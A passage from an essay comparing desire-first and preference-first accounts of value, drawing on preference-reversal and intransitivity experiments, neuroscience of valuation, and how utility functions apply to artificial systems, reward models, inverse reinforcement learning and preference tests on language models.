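Schulz denies that computational efficiency settles the dispute, and one could resist Pollock's argument by making a small change to the preference-first view. Nora could store how strongly she prefers having each feature to lacking it, say 3 for heat, 4 for waking her up, 2 for speed and 1 for cheapness. Coffee is hot and wakes her up, while tea is hot, quick and cheap. Both are hot, so we can ignore heat, and her preference for coffee over tea has a strength of 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. She would store the same four numbers if they were strengths of desire instead. Coffee would then score 7 and tea 6, and the difference would again be 1.

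Pollock's argument therefore works against storing a ranking of whole outcomes, which matters for anyone who thinks the rankings in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or Savage's are causally basic. The argument doesn't show that each stored state concerns only one thing, but a graded preference for heat over its absence is hard to tell from a desire for heat. To make the difference more than verbal, a preference-first theorist would have to show that Nora compares hot drinks with drinks that aren't hot, rather than just responding to the heat.

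The two views differ more when a feature comes in amounts. Pollock suggests storing a function for such features, such as one that gives the value of any sum of money. A preference-first theorist could instead propose storing a function of *two* sums, which gives the strength of the preference for one over the other. This can be just as compact, and the strengths don't have to add up. For example, the preference for £18 over £4 could be stronger than the preferences for £18 over £8 and for £8 over £4 combined. Some economists think people do choose this way, and that their preferences can form cycles as a result.

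### Choosing and pricing

Preferences can form a cycle if they are basic, but not if they reflect desires of fixed strength. This gives the preference-first view an advantage in explaining choices that look cyclic.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found many such choices by offering students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for.

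In the first experiment, 173 students chose between safer and riskier bets without playing them. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but after 83 percent of these choices they put a higher price on the riskier one. After choosing the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6 percent of the time. They rated their preferences for the safer bets as equally strong whether or not their prices agreed with their choices, so they had not simply been indifferent.

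Lichtenstein and Slovic also considered whether the students had one true order for each pair and sometimes misreported it. Under the version of this hypothesis that best fits the data, the two kinds of mismatch would be equally common, but one made up 42.5 percent of all responses and the other 3.1 percent.

In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and won real money. They chose and priced every bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still put a higher price on a riskier bet they had rejected. The experimenter then interviewed these eleven to try to change their minds. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only when the experimenter explained how he could exploit their answers to take their points for nothing, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic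 later found similar reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. To choose between two bets, they can compare chances with chances and payoffs with payoffs. One student said his view of what the riskier bet was worth "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

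These reversals are evidence against the simplest desire-first view, on which a desire of fixed strength for each bet determines both the price a student gives it and whether he chooses it. But they are equally evidence against a fixed preference between the bets that shows up in both tasks. Suppose a student prices the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $4, but chooses the safer one. His preferences form a cycle only if his prices show which sums of money he finds exactly as good as each bet. If pricing and choosing are different processes, there may be no cycle in his choices. The student's remark gives the desire-first view a little support, since it suggests people can evaluate a bet on its own, although they don't rely on that evaluation when they choose.

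Economists raised another problem with the prices. To encourage honest answers, experimenters often draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. An expected utility maximiser does best by stating exactly what the bet is worth to her. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that this need not be true of someone who violates Independence, so a reversal could be a sign that she violates Independence, not Transitivity. This possibility can't explain the first experiment, which used no such procedure, but it gave economists a reason to look for cycles without asking for prices.

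### Cycles without prices

In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) asked 200 people only to choose between two options at a time. Each participant held a sealed ticket with a number from 1 to 100, and that number determined what the options paid. Here is one set of three options.

| Option | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
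|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Each person answered twenty questions, and a die roll decided which answer to play for real. Fifteen of the questions came from five sets of three options, with one question for each pair in a set. The researchers put most related questions on the same sheet and let people go back and change their answers, to discourage careless cycles.

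They expected cycles in one direction, with B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C. They based this on regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden had proposed in 1982. In this theory, a person compares what two options would give her on each ticket, and a large difference counts for more than the smaller differences that add up to it. Suppose her utilities for £0, £4, £8 and £18 are 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.8, and she squares each difference in utility before weighting it by its probability.

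| Choice | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | 0.3 × 1.5² = 0.675 | 0.3 × 1.3² = 0.507 | B |
| C or B | 0.4 × 1² = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 | C |
| A or C | 0.3 × 1.8² = 0.972 | 0.7 × 1² = 0.7 | A |

If she did not square the differences, she would maximise expected utility. A, B and C would score 0.84, 0.9 and 1, and she would choose C over A. Squaring changes this one choice because the difference between £18 and £4 is the largest she considers.

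The 200 people gave 1,000 sets of three answers. Of these, 169 formed a cycle in the predicted direction and 35 in the opposite direction. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, we would expect about 125 cycles in each direction, so the evidence for real cycles is their direction rather than their number. Ninety-eight people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both and 72 in neither.

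*Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* reports the same pattern in later experiments, but it was stronger when people saw the payoffs lined up in a table than when they read a separate description of each option. So people may make the comparisons in regret theory partly because the table makes them easier. Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found cycles in both directions within one group of people, so regret is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

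Even if regret theory is right, these cycles don't show that preferences between outcomes are basic. In the worked example, the utilities of the four sums never change, and the person always prefers more money to less. Her preferences cycle among gambles, so the cycle belongs to her choiceworthiness ranking, which also depends on her beliefs about the tickets. A desire-first theorist can say that she has desires of fixed strength for sums of money and combines them in an unusual way. The theorist only has to give up the idea that she also has a desire of fixed strength for each gamble and acts on the stronger one. A preference-first theorist can explain the same choices with a function of two sums and no separate utilities. To tell the views apart using cycles, we would need cycles among outcomes that people are certain to get, and evidence that their desires didn't change between choices.

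### Changing desires and random errors

Desires could change without any influence from the options. Suppose Nora wakes up in one of three moods, each equally often, and ranks three drinks as follows:

- *Sleepy.* Coffee, tea, juice.
- *Anxious.* Tea, juice, coffee.
- *Rushed.* Juice, coffee, tea.

Each ranking is transitive. But if we offer her two drinks at a time over many mornings, she will choose coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each two-thirds of the time. If we recorded only her usual choice from each pair, we would find a cycle. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) give an example with this structure in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* to explain why researchers have argued about cycles for so long.

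In 1993, Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments of Loomes and colleagues and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the choices. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna designed pairs of lotteries over which people's preferences might cycle, and looked for cycles while allowing for such explanations. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count Butler and Pogrebna's results as evidence of real cycles, but Michael Birnbaum answered that changing preferences and random errors together could also produce these choices.

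Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to settle the matter with response times. People usually decide faster when they find one option much better than the other. If Nora prefers coffee to tea and sometimes picks tea by mistake, most of her mistakes should therefore be slow. Let X(t) be the share of occasions on which she chooses an option x over an option y within t seconds, and let Y(t) be the share on which she chooses y over x within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that her choices reveal a preference for x if

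X(t) ≥ Y(t) for every t,

and a strict preference if the left side is larger for some t. In other words, whatever deadline we set, she must have chosen x within it at least as often as y.

The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors except that they average out to zero. If Nora's desires vary with her mood from morning to morning, the test reveals a preference equal to the average difference between her desires for the two drinks. Average differences add up just as fixed ones do, so moods can't produce a cycle of revealed preferences unless they depend on which drinks we offer her.

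Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. One participant chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 on 65 percent of occasions, and chose the $425 lottery over a 35 percent chance of $450 on 90 percent. But the participant also chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one on 60 percent of occasions. The response times confirmed all three preferences, which formed a cycle. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, but the researchers did not count it because the response times did not confirm one of the three preferences.

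The test could not determine every preference. In the possible cycles where it could, the typical participant's preferences were cyclic about 20 percent of the time in one experiment and 9 percent in the other. In the most common pattern, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but turned down the combined exchange when it was offered all at once.

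This is much better evidence of cycles than choices alone could provide. It implies that people's strengths of preference between lotteries don't always add up, so we can't treat them all as differences between two desires for lotteries. But it doesn't follow that people have basic preferences between lotteries. Someone might compare the chances of winning when the prizes are similar, and compare the prizes when they differ a lot. This rule could produce fast, consistent and cyclic choices, and it requires only that she wants to win and wants the prize to be large.

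### How desires could produce a cycle

A desire-first theorist could say that the strength of a desire depends on the alternative. Perhaps Nora wants coffee more when she could have tea than when she could have juice. If strengths can vary without restriction, we can describe every possible cycle of preferences in terms of desires, but we can't explain why she has this cycle rather than another. A desire whose strength depends on the particular alternative is also effectively a comparative state. The desire-first theorist therefore needs an independent account of when strengths change and by how much.

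Appealing to several desires at once is more promising. Suppose Nora's three lists rank the drinks by taste, by how calm they leave her and by how quickly she can make them, rather than by her mood. If she picks whichever of two drinks is better on more of these points, she will choose coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, all on the same morning and without error. Her desires for taste, calm and speed can have fixed strengths throughout, but she has no overall desire for each drink that determines her choice. As with the cakes, a preference-first theorist can answer that she is comparing the drinks on each point and that these comparisons are basic.

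People may also misjudge what they want. In the comments on *Desires and Preferences*, the blogger pointed out that someone could then be disposed to choose the thing she wants less. He thought this might be an advantage, because it could help explain weakness of will. But such misjudgements would make choices poorer evidence of desires, and we would still have to explain why most of the misjudgements in the experiment by Loomes and colleagues went in the same direction.

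Schulz's argument thus works best against the view that each option as a whole has one fixed strength of desire. His opponent can abandon that view and keep desires for features as the basic states, but she then needs a further account of how people combine them. Preference-first theorists face a similar choice. If Nora adds up graded preferences for features over their absence, her ranking will always be transitive, so the reply that made preferences as easy to store as desires explains cycles no better than desires do. A function of two amounts is also easy to store and can produce cycles, but it has to take the right form to explain why people's preferences form cycles in some cases and not in others.

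### Values in the brain

We can't tell from choices alone whether the brain evaluates options separately before it compares them. In a review of the neuroscience of goal-directed choice, Antonio Rangel describes a process in which it does. Someone choosing a meal from a buffet works out what each dish would lead to, assigns the dish a value equal to the reward she expects, and selects the dish with the highest value. If this is how people choose, something like a desire for each dish comes before any preference between them.

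Experiments on monkeys provide some support. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, made while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They inferred the juices' relative value from the monkeys' choices. The activity of some neurons rose with the value of one of the juices offered, whichever juice the monkey chose. In 2008, they reported an experiment with three juices, in which such a neuron's response to a juice did not depend on which other juice was available.

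If the brain held only comparisons between pairs, we would expect the response to change with the alternative. This result therefore distinguishes between the views better than most evidence from choices does. Some neuroscientists dispute the usual interpretation, however. They argue that the brain may not compute an overall value for each option, since an animal can choose between two things on the basis of a single difference. Activity that rises with value is also weaker evidence if it could reflect something else that correlates with value, such as attention.

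The signals don't seem to measure desire on a fixed scale either. Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. If a monkey can get at most three drops of a juice in one series of trials and ten in another, two drops produce a larger response in the first series. This gives desire-first theorists the kind of independent account of changing strengths they need, because the change depends on the recent range of amounts and not on the particular alternative. But once the neurons have adapted to a series, each amount of juice still has a single value, so this adaptation would not by itself make choices within that series cyclic.

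Human learning shows a stronger effect of context. In an experiment that Stefano Palminteri and colleagues published in 2015, people learned about pairs of symbols by trial and error. In some pairs, one symbol won money 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. In other pairs, one symbol lost money 25 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. The researchers then asked people to choose between symbols from different pairs. For pairs where people had seen the results of both symbols on every trial, they tended to prefer the symbol that lost money 25 percent of the time to the one that won money 25 percent of the time.

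The participants had never chosen between these two symbols before, so they could not have been relying on a stored preference between them. They must have learned something about each symbol separately, as a desire-first theorist would expect. But if they had learned how much money each symbol brought, they would have picked the one that won money. Most likely, they had learned how well each symbol did compared with the symbol it had been paired with.

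## When does an artificial system have a utility function?

Experiments on brains can only suggest how people store values. We know how some artificial systems store them, because engineers designed both the stored numbers and the rule that turns them into choices. These systems let us check whether an agent can choose consistently without a separate value for each option.

People may mean any of three things when they say that a system has a utility function. They may mean only that some utility function fits everything the system has done, that a utility function predicts what it will do in new situations, or that a state inside the system plays the role of utility, so that changing this state would change its choices. A chess program that scores positions and moves to the one with the highest score has a utility function in all three senses. A broken coffee machine that dispenses drinks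 at random has one only in the sense that some function fits what it has already done.

### A utility function for anything

Every system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of what the system actually does and 0 to every other history. The broken coffee machine maximises such a function, and so does the stamp collector who traded her way back to stamp A and lost thirty cents.

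No utility function over the stamps fits the collector's cyclic preferences. But if the outcomes are whole histories, having A at the start is a different outcome from having A after three trades, and we can give the second a higher utility. We can write this function down only after we have seen what the collector does, though, so we can't use it to predict the collector's choices.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a similar result about beliefs and goals together. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Their systems receive sensor readings and produce actions. To interpret a system, we imagine an environment for it and choose an event there that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give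 a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents the system's supposed beliefs as well as its goal.

Every system has a permissible interpretation, since we can imagine an environment where success is impossible whatever the system does. If a system's behaviour is deterministic, there is also an interpretation on which that behaviour is the *only* optimal one, because we can imagine that any other action would permanently ruin its chances of success. A system that acts at random has no such interpretation, because some deterministic behaviour would always do at least as well.

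McGregor and colleagues compare this with the representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes an agent's utilities up to scale and an added constant, but it starts from the agent's preferences. If we start from behaviour alone, the permissible interpretations can have almost nothing in common. Suppose a robot's first move either succeeds and takes it to a room where button A brings another success, or fails and takes it to a room where button B brings success. The robot can't tell the rooms apart, but it has a 90 percent chance of being in the room where A works. If its goal is to succeed at least once, it should press B, because A works only if it has already succeeded. An observer who sees it press B could say that it is sure it is in the room where B works, or that it thinks this unlikely but has no use for a second success. As with state-dependent utility, the same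 behaviour fits different divisions into belief and desire. The framework does not yet provide a way to tell which interpretation is better.

### Utility functions that predict

One way to narrow the choice is to test how well a utility function predicts the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure of this. The method works out how agents at every level of competence would behave if they had a given utility function, finds the level that best predicts the system's behaviour, and compares that prediction with a random guess.

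In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. We predict that the mouse will choose each direction with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the utility of going that way and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better one. Setting β to ln 2 predicts the 80 percent exactly. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that we gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for a coin toss:

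0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative.

The measure excludes the trivial utility functions only if we choose carefully what the utilities are about. If we allow utilities for the mouse's own movements, every deterministic mouse gets the top score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. They prefer variables that a system affects but does not choose directly, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

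A utility function that predicts behaviour well may not be the one that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best way for an agent to cross a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true goal fell as the goal grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. The score stayed high when the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

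Predictions can also fail when the situation changes. If the cheese is always in the right-hand corner during training, a mouse that likes cheese will behave the same way as one that likes that corner. We can tell which the mouse likes only by moving the cheese or by looking inside the mouse.

### Do capable systems have to avoid exploitation?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that sufficiently capable systems will have utility functions in more than the trivial sense. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, like the stamp collector. Developers will train such weaknesses out of capable systems, so these systems will satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then lets us represent them as maximising expected utility.

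In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker connect the axioms to expected utility, but not to losing money. That connection requires separate arguments, which Johan Gustafsson examines in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money-pump argument for an axiom aims to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates it would sometimes pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

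Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the agent who could not rank a friend against $1,000 or $1,100. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

An agent with this gap seems open to exploitation. Suppose it can either take the egg and a dollar, or move on and choose between the egg alone and the album. It doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg either, so it may then take the egg and end up a dollar worse off. But Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the egg and the dollar, it would then take the album,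 which goes against none of its preferences because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

The policy never forces the agent to act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Both later options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

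One could object that an agent with this policy behaves as if its preferences were complete, because after it refuses the egg and the dollar, it treats the album as at least as good. But if we had offered only the egg and the album, it might have taken the egg. No utilities for the three prizes fit both choices, since the album would have to be worth more than the egg in one case and no more in the other. We could fit both by counting the earlier refusal as part of the outcome, but that is a step towards giving every history its own utility.

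Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness. A separate problem for Continuity is that an agent can violate it without a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent that refuses any chance of a catastrophe would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be extravagant, but the agent gets a reduction in risk that it cares about.

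It is also doubtful that capable systems would avoid every exploitable pattern of choice. When three directors vote on three plans, X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X, even if each director's preferences are transitive. Companies still let boards vote, presumably because rivals rarely get the chance to exploit such cycles or because voting has other benefits. Consistency over every possible choice also takes a great deal of computing, which the developer of a trading system might do better to use on improving the system's knowledge of the market. It is more plausible that training will tend to remove exploitable choices in situations that a system often meets and where mistakes are serious.

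Even the stronger conclusion would establish only that we can represent the system by a utility function, not what is inside the system. Meacham and Weisberg's bank machine illustrates that being representable by a utility function is different from having one.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Engineers face the problem when they design an artificial assistant to learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine which reward function is right.

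We can explain a person's behaviour by a reward function together with a planner. The planner is whatever turns her rewards into actions, and it includes all her biases. Suppose Nora always orders coffee. She may like coffee and pick what she likes best, hate coffee and pick what she likes least, or care about nothing and order coffee by reflex. Any reward function can explain her behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that orders coffee whatever the rewards are.

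Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations, which we would normally reject as needlessly complicated, are among the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Nora's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Given this information, we can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. This is a step-by-step version of the trivial utility function, and it takes only a few more lines of code. Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner is just as easy, so we can't use simplicity to decide even whether Nora likes coffee or hates it.

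A realistic explanation would be longer, because it must record each of her biases and how strong it is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner for these people would have to include the size of each effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the result about simplicity also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation was very short.

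Watching Nora in more situations might not help, because each of these explanations can also fit the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one such assumption. People often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

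*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists three assumptions about how an agent chooses, and most programs use one of them. The first is that she always chooses the best option. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The third is that she maximises causal entropy, meaning that she behaves as randomly as she can for the amount of reward she gets.

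The choice of assumption changes what we infer. Suppose Nora has coffee on 75 mornings and tea on 25. If she always chooses the best option, she must value them equally, since otherwise she would have had the same drink every day. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she values coffee more by ln 3, or about 1.1, because she chose it three times as often. If she had a meeting on each of the tea mornings, both answers are probably wrong, and she wanted tea more on those days and coffee more on the others.

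Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that combining observations from several environments narrows the range of possible reward functions if agents maximise causal entropy. But none of the standard assumptions is quite true of people. For example, most programs are built on the assumption that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, whereas behavioural evidence suggests that this rate falls as the rewards get further away in time. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong assumptions led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate ones reduced the errors. They also work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the inference goes wrong. To apply these limits, we need some independent knowledge of how the agent turns rewards into actions, which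 we can get for simple artificial systems by reading the program.

### Systems that store values

Suppose an office robot fetches coffee from either the station café or a machine in the corridor. It stores one number for each action and usually takes the action with the higher number, but occasionally tries the other. After each trip it receives a reward and moves that action's number a tenth of the way towards the reward. Fresh coffee earns 10, stale coffee 2 and machine coffee 5. If half the café's coffee is fresh, the café's number settles around 6, so the robot usually goes there. One stale cup lowers the number from 6 to 5.6. If only a fifth of the café's coffee is fresh, the number falls below 5, and the robot switches to the machine for most trips. Its occasional visits to the café then bring the café's number down to about 3.6.

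In this robot, separate values cause the ranking, and there is no stored comparison between café and machine, as a desire-first theorist would expect. However, the values belong to acts and depend on how often the coffee is fresh, so they resemble degrees of choiceworthiness more than desires. The café's value fell even though the reward for fresh coffee stayed at 10. That reward is a better candidate for the strength of a desire, but it belongs to the training procedure. If we stop the learning and the rewards, the robot will go on choosing by its stored values. A robot would fit the desire-first view more closely if it stored a value for each kind of coffee and a probability of getting it, and multiplied the two.

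Engineers can also build a robot that stores comparisons. In a duelling bandit problem, the learner is told which of two options was better but never receives a reward. It can keep a table of how often each option has been better than each of the others, and choose by looking up the relevant pair. If the comparisons are orderly, this robot and one that stores values can make the same choices among certain outcomes and gambles. Both then satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the theorem assigns them the same utilities, even though values are causally basic in one and comparisons in the other.

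### Systems that learn from comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. One common method uses these judgements to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score. It usually relies on a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

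1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 1.1 more than B, this probability is about 75 percent. A gap of 2.2 gives about 90 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the zero point is arbitrary.

The size of the gaps, however, reflects how consistently judges prefer one answer to the other, whereas the gaps between von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities reflect attitudes to gambles. Neither has to match how much better people find one answer than the other. If two answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, nearly every judge will prefer the correct one, so the gap will be large even if nobody cares much about spelling.

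A reward model is trained on preferences between answers, but the trained model scores each answer separately. We compare two answers by subtracting one score from the other. This limits what the model can learn. For example, Nora's three moods led her to choose coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, each two-thirds of the time. A table of how often she chose each drink in each pair would preserve this cycle, but if we fit one score per drink, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts that she will choose each drink in a pair half the time.

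A reward model doesn't act on its scores. Developers use them to train a separate language model, raising the probability of answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The method still uses Bradley and Terry's rule, but it takes the score of an answer to be

β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

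where β is a constant that the developers choose. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give answers A and B, and the trained one is nine times as likely to give A. If β is 0.5, the gap between the scores is 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1, so the trained model implies a 75 percent chance that a judge will prefer A.

We can therefore calculate a score for every answer, but it doesn't follow that the trained model uses these scores. The scores also depend on the original model, which the developers can delete without changing what the trained model does. If the same trained model had come from a different original model, its answers would have different scores. The method requires only that the trained model produce text with certain probabilities. The model need not contain a value for each answer or a comparison between answers.

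Conversely, some reinforcement learners start with rewards for single outcomes, adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, and end up storing only those probabilities. The table lists what each system learns from and what its design requires it to store.

| System | Learns from | Stores when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee robot with values | Rewards for single outcomes | One value per action |
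| Duelling bandit with a table | Comparisons | One figure per pair |
| Reward model | Comparisons | A way to score single answers |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | Probabilities of text |
| Learner that adjusts probabilities directly | Rewards for single outcomes | Probabilities of actions |

So the fact that a system learned from preferences doesn't show that preferences are basic in it, just as the fact that Savage constructs utilities from preferences doesn't show that they are basic in people.

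A large network might also develop states that its developers never designed, including something that works like a value. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this for beliefs. The researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal, and trained small programs to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They then tested whether its moves were optimal on the reconstructed map rather than the real one, because a model with a faulty map can miss the goal while still pursuing it.

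To find a utility in the same way, researchers would have to identify a quantity inside the model that rises with the value of an outcome, and check that changing it changes the model's choices. They could then test whether the quantity for coffee stays the same when the alternative changes from tea to juice. If it stayed the same, as the monkeys' neural response to each juice did, it would look more like a desire than a preference.

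## What preference tests on language models show

Most research on what language models prefer starts from their answers, which researchers can collect without looking inside the model. If a model's answers are consistent enough, we can fit utilities to them, as we did for Nora. A few researchers have also looked inside the model for a state that corresponds to these utilities.

### Fitting utilities to answers

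Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer only with the letter of the one it would prefer. They presented every pair in both orders, and for most experiments they repeated each question ten times. According to the main text, they tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the appendix lists 33 models.

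There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection and then added pairs that seemed close in utility or included outcomes they had rarely tested. To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome x a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and chose the values that best predicted the answers by the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

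where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the first with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent. As with Bradley and Terry's rule, the gap between two utilities depends on how consistently the model picks one outcome over the other.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They measured how reliably a model picked the same outcome when they repeated a question or swapped the options, and took this as an indication of completeness. Models with higher MMLU scores were more reliable. But an even split between two outcomes could mean indifference or a preferential gap, and the researchers did not test which it was by adding a small bonus to one outcome.

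To measure transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. It fell below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with 25 percent for a model that answers at random. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out answers more accurately in larger models. So a utility function describes the most capable models' answers well and predicts further answers of the same kind.

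Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. They asked models to compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes, and fitted a utility to each lottery directly. They then compared this utility with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their chances. The two figures could have differed because the prizes' utilities, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, did not come from gambles. They were closer in more capable models.

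They found the same trend when they left the chances unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. This fits the averaging formula in Jeffrey's theory, which means that the fitted utilities depend on beliefs as well as desires. Another experiment supports this, using situations that could lead to better or worse results. The larger the model, the more its utilities for the situations reflected where each was likely to lead, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the chances with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So even if the fitted numbers correspond to something inside a model, it may not be a purely conative state.

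A harder test is whether the utilities also predict answers to questions that don't offer a choice between A and B. One such question was which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict new behaviour, but its strength depends on how many options each question had.

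### When a model can decline to choose

Even capable models sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A in these cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't offer that option. When they averaged over both orders, so that "always A" counted as an even split, the utilities they estimated fitted the answers much better.

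This improvement doesn't establish that the models were indifferent. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to pick A regardless of the outcomes. The tendency will decide the answer only when the model's preference is weak. Averaging over both orders will remove the tendency and improve the fit, even though the model has a preference.

*Utility Engineering* also varied the language, phrasing, option labels and surrounding text, and added typing errors. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes of format had large effects on models' answers to other questions about values. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In an opinion survey, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often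 changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

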